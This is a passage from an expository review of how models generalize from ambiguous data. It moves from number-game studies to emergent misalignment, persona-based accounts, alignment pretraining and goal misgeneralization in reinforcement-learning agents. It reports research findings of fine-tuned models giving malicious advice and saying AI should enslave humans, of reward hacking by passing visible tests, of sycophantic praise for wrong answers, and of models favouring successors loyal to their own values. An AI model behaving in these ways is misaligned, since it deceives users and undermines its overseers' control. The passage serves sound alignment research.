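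Minimum description length gives the same answer. Identifying one of 50 numbers takes 5.64 bits and identifying one of ten takes 3.32, so the longer rule, "ends in 3", saves 2.32 bits per example and makes up for its extra 5 bits after about 2.2 examples. The narrowest rule, a list of the four numbers, doesn't give the shortest description, because it would take about 26.6 bits to write down and would save only another 1.32 bits per example compared with "ends in 3".

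The principle doesn't help with 7, 11, 15 if each candidate rule produces just one sequence.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow this principle. Four numbers ending in 3 would be a suspicious coincidence if the program could have produced any odd number. The researchers gave five models 146 sets of one to four numbers, each set compatible with at least two of 33 rules, and asked whether the program would also produce various other numbers. They compared the models' answers with people's answers in an earlier experiment. They also made a version with cities, in which Austin, Dallas and Houston would suggest Texas more than the United States.

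When simply asked, the models mostly did not increasingly favor the narrowest rule as examples were added. They tended to say yes to almost everything. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, said yes to 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, improved slightly with three or four examples.

GPT-4o identified the properties of individual numbers almost perfectly, but it used them much better when the prompt listed them, for example by stating that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. Its preference for the narrowest rule then came close to people's. Two worked examples with short explanations had a similar effect. The other models' results were less consistent.

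So a model may fail to choose a rule because it never considers that rule, which is also a problem in interpreting people's choices. The list of properties brings such rules into consideration, but it also reveals which kinds of rule the researchers have in mind. People in the original experiment had no such list.

### More recent comparisons with people

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found nearly the opposite error in o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Given a single number, o1-mini usually accepted only that number. People also accepted some numbers that were close to it and some that shared a property with it, such as being a multiple of 5. With four examples, o1-mini fitted the researchers' Bayesian model about as well as people did.

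That Bayesian model includes both mathematical rules and intervals, such as "20 to 30". An adjustable number sets the share of the prior given to rules. The best value was 0.9 for people. For o1-mini it was 1, leaving intervals with no probability. The researchers then changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version best matched each set of answers. Lower figures in the table mean a closer match.

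| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| full model, with the best-fitting prior | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| uses only the concept with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People's answers looked like an average over several concepts. The version of the model that best matched o1-mini ignores the prior and picks the concept with the highest likelihood. By the size principle, this is the narrowest concept that contains the examples. After one example, that concept contains only the example itself, which could explain why o1-mini rejected every other number. Even this version matched o1-mini less closely than the full model matched people.

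The table also suggests that the size principle matters less to people than the textbook account implies, because removing it barely worsened the match. In the same study, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B generalized less than o1-mini and showed less systematic patterns, so o1-mini's behaviour was not typical of language models.

Newer models can still differ sharply from people. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and ran them on 50 language models. In one number-game case, the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether the program was likely to produce 41. Only 18% of people said yes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs. Their shared explanation was that all the numbers are odd.

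"Odd" is the only one of Padmanabhan and colleagues' 33 rules that fits these three numbers, so a learner that considers only those rules has to accept 41. A learner that also considers intervals could instead choose the numbers from 15 to 39. There are 25 of these, half as many as there are odd numbers up to 100, so each example is twice as likely under the interval, and the three together are eight times as likely. If these were the only two candidates and had equal priors, the probability that 41 belongs would be 1 in 9, or 11%. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that people divide their guesses between numbers that follow the rule and numbers that resemble the examples, while the models use the first compact rule that fits.

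This case is weak evidence about how often models and people disagree. Wu and colleagues picked it from a ranking of the largest disagreements and call their examples "illustrative rather than representative". Only 11 people answered the question, so the 18% is two people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

Repeated answers from one model also varied less than answers from different people. Across the experiments, GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the variability of people's answers, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. A model can give the same answer every time while assigning some probability to another, as text-davinci-003 did with the integer sequences. Gemini's estimates of how a group of people would respond were much closer to the human distribution than its own repeated answers were. Unanimous runs therefore show which rule a model applies by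 default, but the model may still represent the alternatives.

### Shortest, most familiar or easiest to put into words

The rule "all odd numbers" can be written as a short program, is common in text and is easy to state. A model could learn it for any of these reasons.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested simplicity more directly in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They showed GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits with labels that fitted two rules, copying the first digit and taking the majority of three particular digits. On strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 followed the copying rule. It mostly switched to the majority rule when the examples contradicted copying, so it could use either. But copying the first digit is also easier to describe, and probably more familiar, than taking the majority of three particular digits.

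Experiments with small Transformers help explain where a preference for the simpler rule can come from. The networks trained on sequences in which the next symbol depended on either the previous symbol or the previous three. A rule that uses three symbols can also fit any sequence of the first kind by ignoring the two earlier symbols. Yet when a new sequence depended only on the previous symbol, the trained networks predicted from that symbol alone.

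Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The training data contained both families equally often, so their prior probabilities were equal, but the complex family spreads its probability over many more possible sequences. With three symbols, the simple family has 6 adjustable probabilities and the complex one has 54. In a long sequence of T symbols, each adjustable probability adds a penalty of about ½ log2 T bits. By this rough approximation, the complex family's 48 extra probabilities add a penalty of nearly 200 bits for 300 symbols, and they improve the fit only if the earlier symbols matter. This is similar to the size principle, applied to families of rules.

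Networks trained only on the complex family did not show this preference. They used the previous three symbols even when one was enough. So the architecture alone did not produce the preference, and a prompted model may favour simple rules because its training text contained many patterns that simple rules explain.

Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) give evidence that familiarity plays a role in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*. They showed small pretrained models four words from a category, such as birds or sports, and measured how the context changed each model's internal representation of the last word. They could predict much of this change by averaging the four words' initial representations and applying one fixed transformation that strengthens some features and weakens others. The same transformation worked for many categories, and a more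 flexible one did no better.

The models thus seem to have learned in advance which features words are likely to share. For instance, robin, heron, parrot and finch are all birds and all have a vowel as their second letter. A very short program could check the second letter, but a model that has learned to emphasize meaning would continue with another bird. The experiment used mostly familiar categories, so it doesn't show how models handle categories they have rarely seen.

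*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) measures description length by treating a language model as the computer and an English description as the program. The length of a description is the sum of −log2 p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program because it consists of a few predictable words and the model can recall the list. The paper adds to this length the logarithm of the number of tokens processed while working out the answer, which gives a difficulty score. Across twelve language models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.79 with performance on sequence problems.

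This measure is useful for predicting which problems models can solve, but it combines all three explanations because a familiar rule usually has a likely wording, which counts as short. The test also deliberately leaves out ambiguous sequences, as a test of ability should, but a test of which rule a model prefers needs them. Hernández-Orallo gives the example a, b, b, c, c, where the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

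Researchers could separate program length from the other two explanations by using sequences for which the familiar rule needs the longer program. For example, 2, 3, 5 fits the formula 2^x + 1, with x counting up from 0, which gives 9 next. The prime numbers also fit and give 7, and the Fibonacci sequence, another familiar candidate, gives 8. In a language with ordinary arithmetic but no built-in test for primes, the formula is much shorter than a program for the primes. The primes are probably more familiar, and they have a one-word name. If models consistently followed the familiar rule across many such sequences, that would count against program length, but it would not separate familiarity from ease of wording.

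Made-up names could change how easily a model can refer to a rule without changing how often the rule appeared in its training data. One prompt could define both rules, giving one a single invented word and the other only a long description, and a second prompt could swap them. Because both rules would appear in every prompt, the names wouldn't hint at the answer the researchers wanted, as Si and colleagues' label words did.

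Testing the effect of familiarity directly would require control over the training data. Researchers could train small models from scratch on sequences from two unnamed rules, varying how often each rule appears, and then prompt the models with examples that fit both. If the models followed the more frequent rule, whichever one it was, familiarity would be the better explanation. If they still followed the shorter rule when both were equally frequent, they would have a preference for short rules that neither names nor frequency could explain.

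## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

When researchers fine-tune a language model on a small set of similar examples, at least two kinds of rule fit the data. One is "do this on questions like these", and the other is "be the kind of speaker who does this everywhere". They agree on every training example, so this is strict underdetermination, but almost any question on another subject can distinguish them. Researchers usually want the first kind of rule but sometimes get something closer to the second.

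In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three passes through 208 examples. Every prompt asked for a bird species, and every answer was a name that people used in the nineteenth century but no longer use. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

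The researchers call this *weird generalization*. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when a user asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Training had strengthened internal features related to Israel in general but not those related to Israeli food. Selected experiments also worked on open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

### A choice between three speakers

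Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule. A modern speaker would hardly ever give only outdated bird names. A nineteenth-century speaker would, and so would someone who sounds nineteenth-century when naming birds but is otherwise modern. For the bird data D,

P(D | modern) ≪ P(D | old everywhere) = P(D | old for birds only)

Suppose an old-fashioned speaker is 500 times as likely as a modern one to give each outdated name. Three examples then multiply the odds against the modern speaker by 125 million. But all 208 examples leave the odds between the other two speakers unchanged, so those odds depend only on the prior.

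Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning in effect penalizes the birds-only speaker for being more complex. As indirect evidence, they cite work by Turner and colleagues on malicious medical advice, in which models that misbehaved only on medical questions needed larger weights than broadly misbehaving models to fit the training data equally well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that also found the general solution easier to reach than the narrow one. Betley, Cocola and colleagues say the same tests could be applied to the bird names, but they do not report doing so.

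A difference in weight size would itself need an explanation, and the researchers look for one in pretraining. GPT-4.1's pretraining data probably included many texts with nineteenth-century speakers and none with a speaker who acts like a Victorian only when someone mentions birds. They also used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, so the fine-tuned model probably relied on representations it already had.

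They call this an explanation after the fact, and they offer no general theory of which narrow data will have broad effects. Their caution seems right, because the opposite result would have been about as easy to explain. If the model had given outdated bird names but otherwise modern answers, it could have seemed to be imitating a modern person quoting an old bird book.

The result can also depend on the random seed. In another experiment, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained models to associate codes with US presidents. Only some runs extended the pattern to presidents missing from the training data. Those runs went from chance to perfect accuracy on the missing presidents during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in training loss. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so the pretrained prior alone can't explain the difference. Similarly, description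 length alone couldn't explain why different seeds led to opposite grammar rules.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

The best-known case of broad change came earlier, in *Emergent Misalignment*. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to coding and asserted that AI should enslave humans. They called this spread from a narrow task to broadly harmful behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

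*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model fine-tuned on 6,000 coding tasks. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

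Their most informative control used the same insecure code, but users explicitly asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the code can't be the whole cause. The researchers suggest that the assistant's apparent intent is what matters.

Bayes' rule can show why the request matters. The table compares three assistants, using invented numbers for the priors and for the chance that each one writes insecure code.

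| Assistant | Prior | Insecure after a plain request | Insecure when asked for | Posterior after ten plain requests | Posterior after ten explicit requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 99.9% | 1% | 90% | 0% | 99.9% |
| malicious everywhere | 0.09% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.09% |
| malicious only in code | 0.01% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |

When the user makes a plain request, a helpful assistant is a very poor explanation of the insecure code, so one of the other two must replace it. When the user asks for insecure code, all three assistants explain it equally well, and the helpful one keeps its large prior. The benign reason therefore lets the original assistant fit the data, so it doesn't need to be replaced. The narrow malicious rule is no simpler than before.

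The real results were less clear-cut than this calculation. The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time but gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, so it had not simply adopted "malicious everywhere". Betley, Warncke and colleagues also found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in Python code or JSON, a data format, which made the questions more like the training data. The model seems to have learned something between the narrow rule and the broad one, giving fewer misaligned answers as questions become less similar to the training examples.

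### Personas as hypotheses

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea of competing speakers into a general account of AI assistants. A *persona* is a consistent pattern of behaviour, such as that of a real person or a fictional character. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, because predicting what people write requires some representation of their knowledge, aims and style. Later training refines one persona, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that output for that input, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. For instance, wrong answers to medical questions could come from a malicious speaker or a sarcastic one, so training on them should strengthen both personas.

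Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal representations before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active when a model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a feature the model already had. Betley, Warncke and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, so the effect doesn't require the later training that makes a model a safe assistant.

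In the strictest version of this account, fine-tuning is Bayesian updating, in which each example raises the probability of the characters who would have produced it. Marks and colleagues think this version is too strong. They cite a study in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch, which is hard to describe as selecting a character the models could already simulate.

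Another possible explanation involves overlapping features rather than speakers. A model represents more features than it has independent directions to store them in, so the features overlap, and strengthening one can strengthen its neighbours. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) that features tied to training data that causes emergent misalignment lay closer to features for harmful behaviour than features from other data did. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random did.

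The persona and geometric explanations may be compatible, because overlapping features could be how a network stores the expectation that certain traits go together. But if the features for two traits that rarely occur in the same speaker overlapped by accident, only the geometric account would give a reason for behaviour to spread between them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. It also notes that measured misalignment can shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, so small differences between studies mean little.

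### Changing what a model expects of an AI

If pretraining supplies the prior, changing the pretraining text should change later behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to make a successor system loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any training as assistants.

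| Pretraining text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text. They described situations like those in the article questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% did not come only from memorizing the right answers.

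Much of the difference remained after all the models had gone through the same training as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with extra documents about aligned AI then chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The extra documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Extra documents about misaligned AI had a less predictable effect, since the model trained on them also chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model after the later training.

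This is good causal evidence that pretraining affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. It is weaker evidence about the bird names, because Tice and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on narrow, ambiguous data. A model could get its default persona from pretraining while something else determines how far a newly learned behavior spreads.

### When a habit stays local

Fine-tuned models don't always prefer the broad rule. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) note in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that fine-tuning can generalize surprisingly narrowly. They built new data sets and gave models the same information either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt.

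Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer an account of when a habit will stay local. They recount how OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona prompt, after which its chatbot could mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place. In their own experiments, each model learned one of four behaviours, such as using the word "goblin" or praising users' wrong solutions, and it always saw the same introductory prompt during training. The researchers then measured

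narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

They hypothesize that a default persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt produces a character close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default and the habit spreads to other prompts. If the prompt produces a very different character, fine-tuning mostly changes that character.

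To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, before any fine-tuning. Across 120 fine-tuned models, the average correlation between this distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models.

The researchers also changed the distance directly. Before teaching a behaviour under one prompt, they trained the model to respond to unrelated text under that prompt as it would have under another. In the table, narrowness is measured in percentage points, and reward hacking means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

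| Earlier training | Distance from default | "Goblin" | Praise for wrong solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| playful prompt answered like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| playful prompt answered like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| another prompt answered like an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Bringing the playful persona close to the default made all three habits spread more widely, as the hypothesis predicts. Distance does not explain all of the results, though. In the last row the distance barely changed, but narrowness still fell from 26.0 to 16.9 for praise and rose from 18.5 to 26.0 for reward hacking. The effect on "goblin" was fairly small even when the distance fell almost to zero.

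### Attempts to keep the change narrow

Zhao and colleagues also tried to stop a habit from spreading by penalizing the model during training whenever its answers under a reference persona moved away from its original ones. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The penalty works like extra training data for the narrow rule, because it requires the model to behave as before outside the training context. The broad rule, which fit the original data as well as the narrow one, fits worse once the penalty is added.

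A method that takes fewer resources copies the security-class control. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers ask for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and remove the request afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the request with a small, frozen set of weights that already produces the trait. This adapter reduces the error that would otherwise cause the model's other new weights to learn the trait, which is a useful form of gradient starvation. The researchers can later remove the adapter.

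Both methods require knowing which trait to request. Betley, Cocola and colleagues expect this to be hard in practice, since few people teaching a model bird names would think to guard against nineteenth-century opinions.

Stopping training early may also prevent emergent misalignment, but the evidence conflicts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping early avoided it while keeping more than 90% of performance on the training task. For models whose intermediate versions were unavailable, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Betley, Warncke and colleagues were more doubtful, because their Qwen model kept improving at the training task after misalignment began to rise. The disagreement may partly reflect different standards, since 90% of task performance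 isn't enough for someone who needs the last few points.

Changing the training settings may only reduce how much a model learns. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe medical advice and compared how often they gave unsafe answers about medicine and about do-it-yourself repairs. They converted each rate into a position on a bell curve, where 16% is −1, 50% is 0 and 84% is 1. The results from different models and settings then fell close to one straight line. On a line with a slope of 0.5, for example, a rise from 50% to 84% in unsafe medical answers could go with a rise from 16% to 31% in unsafe repair advice.

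Many settings moved a model along the line without changing its slope much, but restricting which layers could change did alter it. The slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Once the model had learned the behaviour well, training only the last layers therefore gave less spread for the same amount of learning. But sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers changed. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that sycophancy carried over to new subjects more strongly than an "evil" character did.

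Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a model to give risky financial advice. No schedule they tried led to meaningfully better behaviour elsewhere with a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the narrow rule is hard to reach with ordinary training, although they tested only one task and one model.

### Short relative to what a model already represents

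In an ordinary programming language, the bird-only rule is much shorter than the nineteenth-century rule. A program could recognize a request for a bird and pick a name from a list, while a program that answered questions on any subject as a nineteenth-century person would have to be enormous. Description length in such a language therefore predicts the wrong result for GPT-4.1.

The prediction changes if we measure only L(rule | model), the length of the instructions needed to turn the pretrained model into one that follows the rule. The pretrained model can already imitate a nineteenth-century speaker, so the instructions for the broad rule only have to select that speaker. The birds-only rule needs the same selection plus a condition. If selecting the speaker takes 20 bits and the condition takes 10 more (both numbers are invented), the broad rule is 1,024 times as likely under the prior.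 In the melody experiment, too, a longer rule had a short description because it used a pattern people already knew.

An older result supports the idea that pretraining shortens such instructions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) measured how many adjustable numbers a model needs to learn a new language task nearly as well as it does with full fine-tuning. Very few were enough for many tasks, and both further pretraining and larger models reduced the number. The paper describes pretraining as learning how to compress the average language task.

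The weak point in this explanation is that "only for birds" should not need many bits, since GPT-4.1 can surely recognize a question about birds. One answer is that every training prompt was about birds, so even a short condition would add length without improving the fit. But by that reasoning the goblin habit would spread widely from every training prompt, and it does not. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest a better answer. A distinctive persona prompt already puts the model in a different internal state, so changing what it does in that state takes no extra condition. A question about birds leaves the assistant's usual persona in place, so limiting the change to birds would require one.

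Which rule is the smaller change also depends on what we compare. The birds-only rule is closer to the original model in behaviour, because it alters fewer of the model's answers. The broad rule is closer only if we compare the instructions or the weights. The penalty that Zhao and colleagues added applies to changes in behaviour, which may be why it favours narrow rules.

Weight size is also a doubtful stand-in for the length of the instructions. *Weight decay* is a standard setting that shrinks weights during training. If models learn broad rules because those rules need smaller weights, stronger weight decay should increase the spread for a given amount of learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it made little difference, at least over the range they tried in one Qwen model. Training may favour small weights even without weight decay, so the result weakens the explanation but does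 not refute it.

### Testing the idea without circularity

As with speed of learning, the argument is circular unless researchers measure each rule's length separately. Marty and colleagues did this for image classifiers by prequential coding, but that method is hard to apply here. To teach the birds-only rule by itself, researchers would have to mix outdated bird names with modern answers to other questions. If the model began to give nineteenth-century answers to those questions, the errors would add to the measured length of the birds-only rule, so the measurement would include the spread it was supposed to predict.

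Measurements taken before fine-tuning, such as the distance Zhao and colleagues used, avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's internal response to each test question before fine-tuning, and this predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well aligned its later answers were. But their method still needs the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, and it mainly predicts which questions will be affected, not which rule the model will learn.

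A more direct test would change the model's prior while keeping the ambiguous data the same. Researchers could continue pretraining two copies of one model. The first would train on documents in which people use outdated bird names but are otherwise modern, and the second on documents in which people use the same names and are nineteenth-century in every other respect too. Both sets would contain each outdated name equally often, so that neither copy learned the names better. The researchers would then fine-tune both copies on the 208 bird examples, with many random seeds, and ask them about telegraphs and states. If pretraining determines how easily a model learns each rule, the first copy should give modern answers more often. If the two copies answered alike, that would be evidence against the pretraining explanation, even if it fits the original result well.

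## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn an unintended goal

A reinforcement-learning agent gets only a score for what it did, whereas each fine-tuning example shows a model the answer researchers want. The agent could therefore learn any goal that would have earned the same score. Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in simple video games, where they could list some of these goals and then build levels in which the goals would lead to different behavior.

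### CoinRun

CoinRun is the game in which an agent ran to the end of the level and generally ignored a misplaced coin. Langosco and colleagues trained that agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. It started at the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles. The coin was worth 10 points, nothing else earned any, and reaching it ended the level. In training the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, so at least three goals would have earned full marks:

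- get the coin
- go to the wall at the end
- keep moving right

The agent ignored misplaced coins, which counts against the goal of getting the coin but not against the goals of reaching the end wall or moving right. To distinguish between those two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so its behaviour matched "keep moving right".

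The agent's training algorithm uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxy goals from the same levels.

"Keep moving right" is shorter than "get the coin" in almost any programming language. Both need the same instructions for avoiding obstacles, but moving right adds only a fixed direction, while getting the coin adds instructions for recognizing the coin, locating it and steering towards it. Langosco and colleagues point out that a proxy may also be easier to learn because it is *denser*, meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often. Every step to the right is progress, while there is only one coin per level. Since moving right is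 both shorter and denser, CoinRun can't show which property explains why the agent learned it.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels prevented most of the failures in the test. Pursuing the coin in those levels could have added at most 0.2 points to the agent's average score. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, researchers at DeepMind instead placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. Their agent then went to the coin wherever it was.

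The two experiments gave different evidence on whether an agent trained only on the original levels ignored the coin completely. The DeepMind agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also tested two goals that are equally long in English. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" both fit the training mazes. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape, much as the image classifiers did.

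In another game, the agent had to open chests, each of which used up one key. It earned a reward for each chest but nothing for picking up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. At least two goals fit these levels:

- open chests, collecting keys only as needed
- collect every key, opening chests along the way

In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which is displayed in a corner of the screen. This behaviour matched the goal of collecting keys.

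"Collect keys and open chests" is a longer statement of a goal than "open chests", but it may lead to a shorter *policy*, which determines what the agent does in each situation. An agent that collects every key in sight never has to work out how many more keys it will need.

An online post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that agents are more likely to learn simpler goals because these take up more of weight space. The post notes that this argument is really about policies, and it assumes that simple goals generally allow simple policies, though the chest game may be an exception. The agent found keys more often than it opened chests, which could also explain the result.

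### Monsters and trees

In one of the two gridworlds in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent moved around a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point if a monster hit it when it had no shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. Each training game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present throughout.

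An agent that collected only apples, or only shields, would have done badly in training. Several more complicated goals fit:

- prefer shields while there are monsters, then collect apples
- always prefer shields to apples
- collect five shields, then apples

In 200-step test games, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. Agents trained on short games still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Their behaviour fell between the first two goals. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

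If we compare the intended goal with a goal that always values shields, any of the three possible answers about length can be right:

| How we write the goal | Intended goal | Goal that always values shields | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| what to collect | shields while monsters exist, then apples | shields and apples | always values shields |
| what earns or loses points | apples +1, collisions −1 | apples +1, shields +1 | about equal |
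| in terms of the game's score | maximize the score | maximize the score plus shields | intended |

The choice of vocabulary determines the ranking, as it did with the toy languages for 7, 11, 15, so the result can't by itself support a preference for short goals.

In the other gridworld, the agent earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew more slowly as fewer remained. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 8.7% with one tree left on the grid and one in a million with none left. The agent learned continually, with no separate test.

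Early on, the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement raised its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both fit its experience. It learned a goal close enough to the first that it removed every tree in most copies of the grid. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to chop only when there were at least seven trees. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

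The agent first learned to chop every tree, a policy that is shorter to describe than one that depends on how many trees are left. But it is debatable whether the agent had the wrong goal. The intended goal, "get as many trees as possible over time", is just as short to describe, and an agent that had never seen an empty grid could have pursued it and still failed because it didn't know how slowly the trees would return.

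The DeepMind researchers say that their designed examples provide little information about how often goals misgeneralize in practice. They also report a case they did not design, in which an existing agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, sometimes with a partner that already knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than it would have by moving randomly. It could observe its negative rewards, but "follow the partner" had worked throughout training and is probably a much shorter policy than finding the order by trial and error. None of these experiments tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to do so for agents with many different training histories.

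### An agent with several tendencies

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents to find cheese in mazes. They placed the cheese at random within a square region at the top right, and varied the region's size between agents. When the region was a single square, the agent learned to go there and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Agents trained with larger regions were more likely to go to the cheese, although location still influenced them until the region was quite large.

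A larger region also changes which goals fit the training data. If the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, an agent that goes to the corner square and stops usually gets no reward, while an agent that goes to the cheese still gets the full reward. A learner that put fit first and used simplicity only to break ties would therefore learn to go to the cheese.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with that region. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes towards the corner, and sometimes to neither. Across about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, the agent reached the cheese in 71.4%.

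Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner: the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when these distances were short. If its only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, the straight-line distances should not affect its choice, because walls can make a nearby square many steps away.

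The network's internals also suggest that the agent has more than one tendency. Mini and colleagues found 11 groups of internal values that tracked the cheese, and they could often send the agent somewhere else by changing a single value. They also measured how the cheese's presence changed the network's internal state, and subtracting that change while the agent ran made it less likely to go to the cheese. A similar adjustment made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and the two adjustments did not cancel out when combined.

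Mini and colleagues conclude that such networks may be best understood as pursuing several goals, depending on context. If so, "Which goal did the agent learn?" may have no single answer, and comparing the lengths of two goals may predict little. Formal tests for a goal don't remove this difficulty. Langosco and colleagues ask whether pursuit of some goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed set of responses to its surroundings does. A mouse that goes directly to the corner in one maze and to the cheese in the next could pass this test both times without having the same goal in both.

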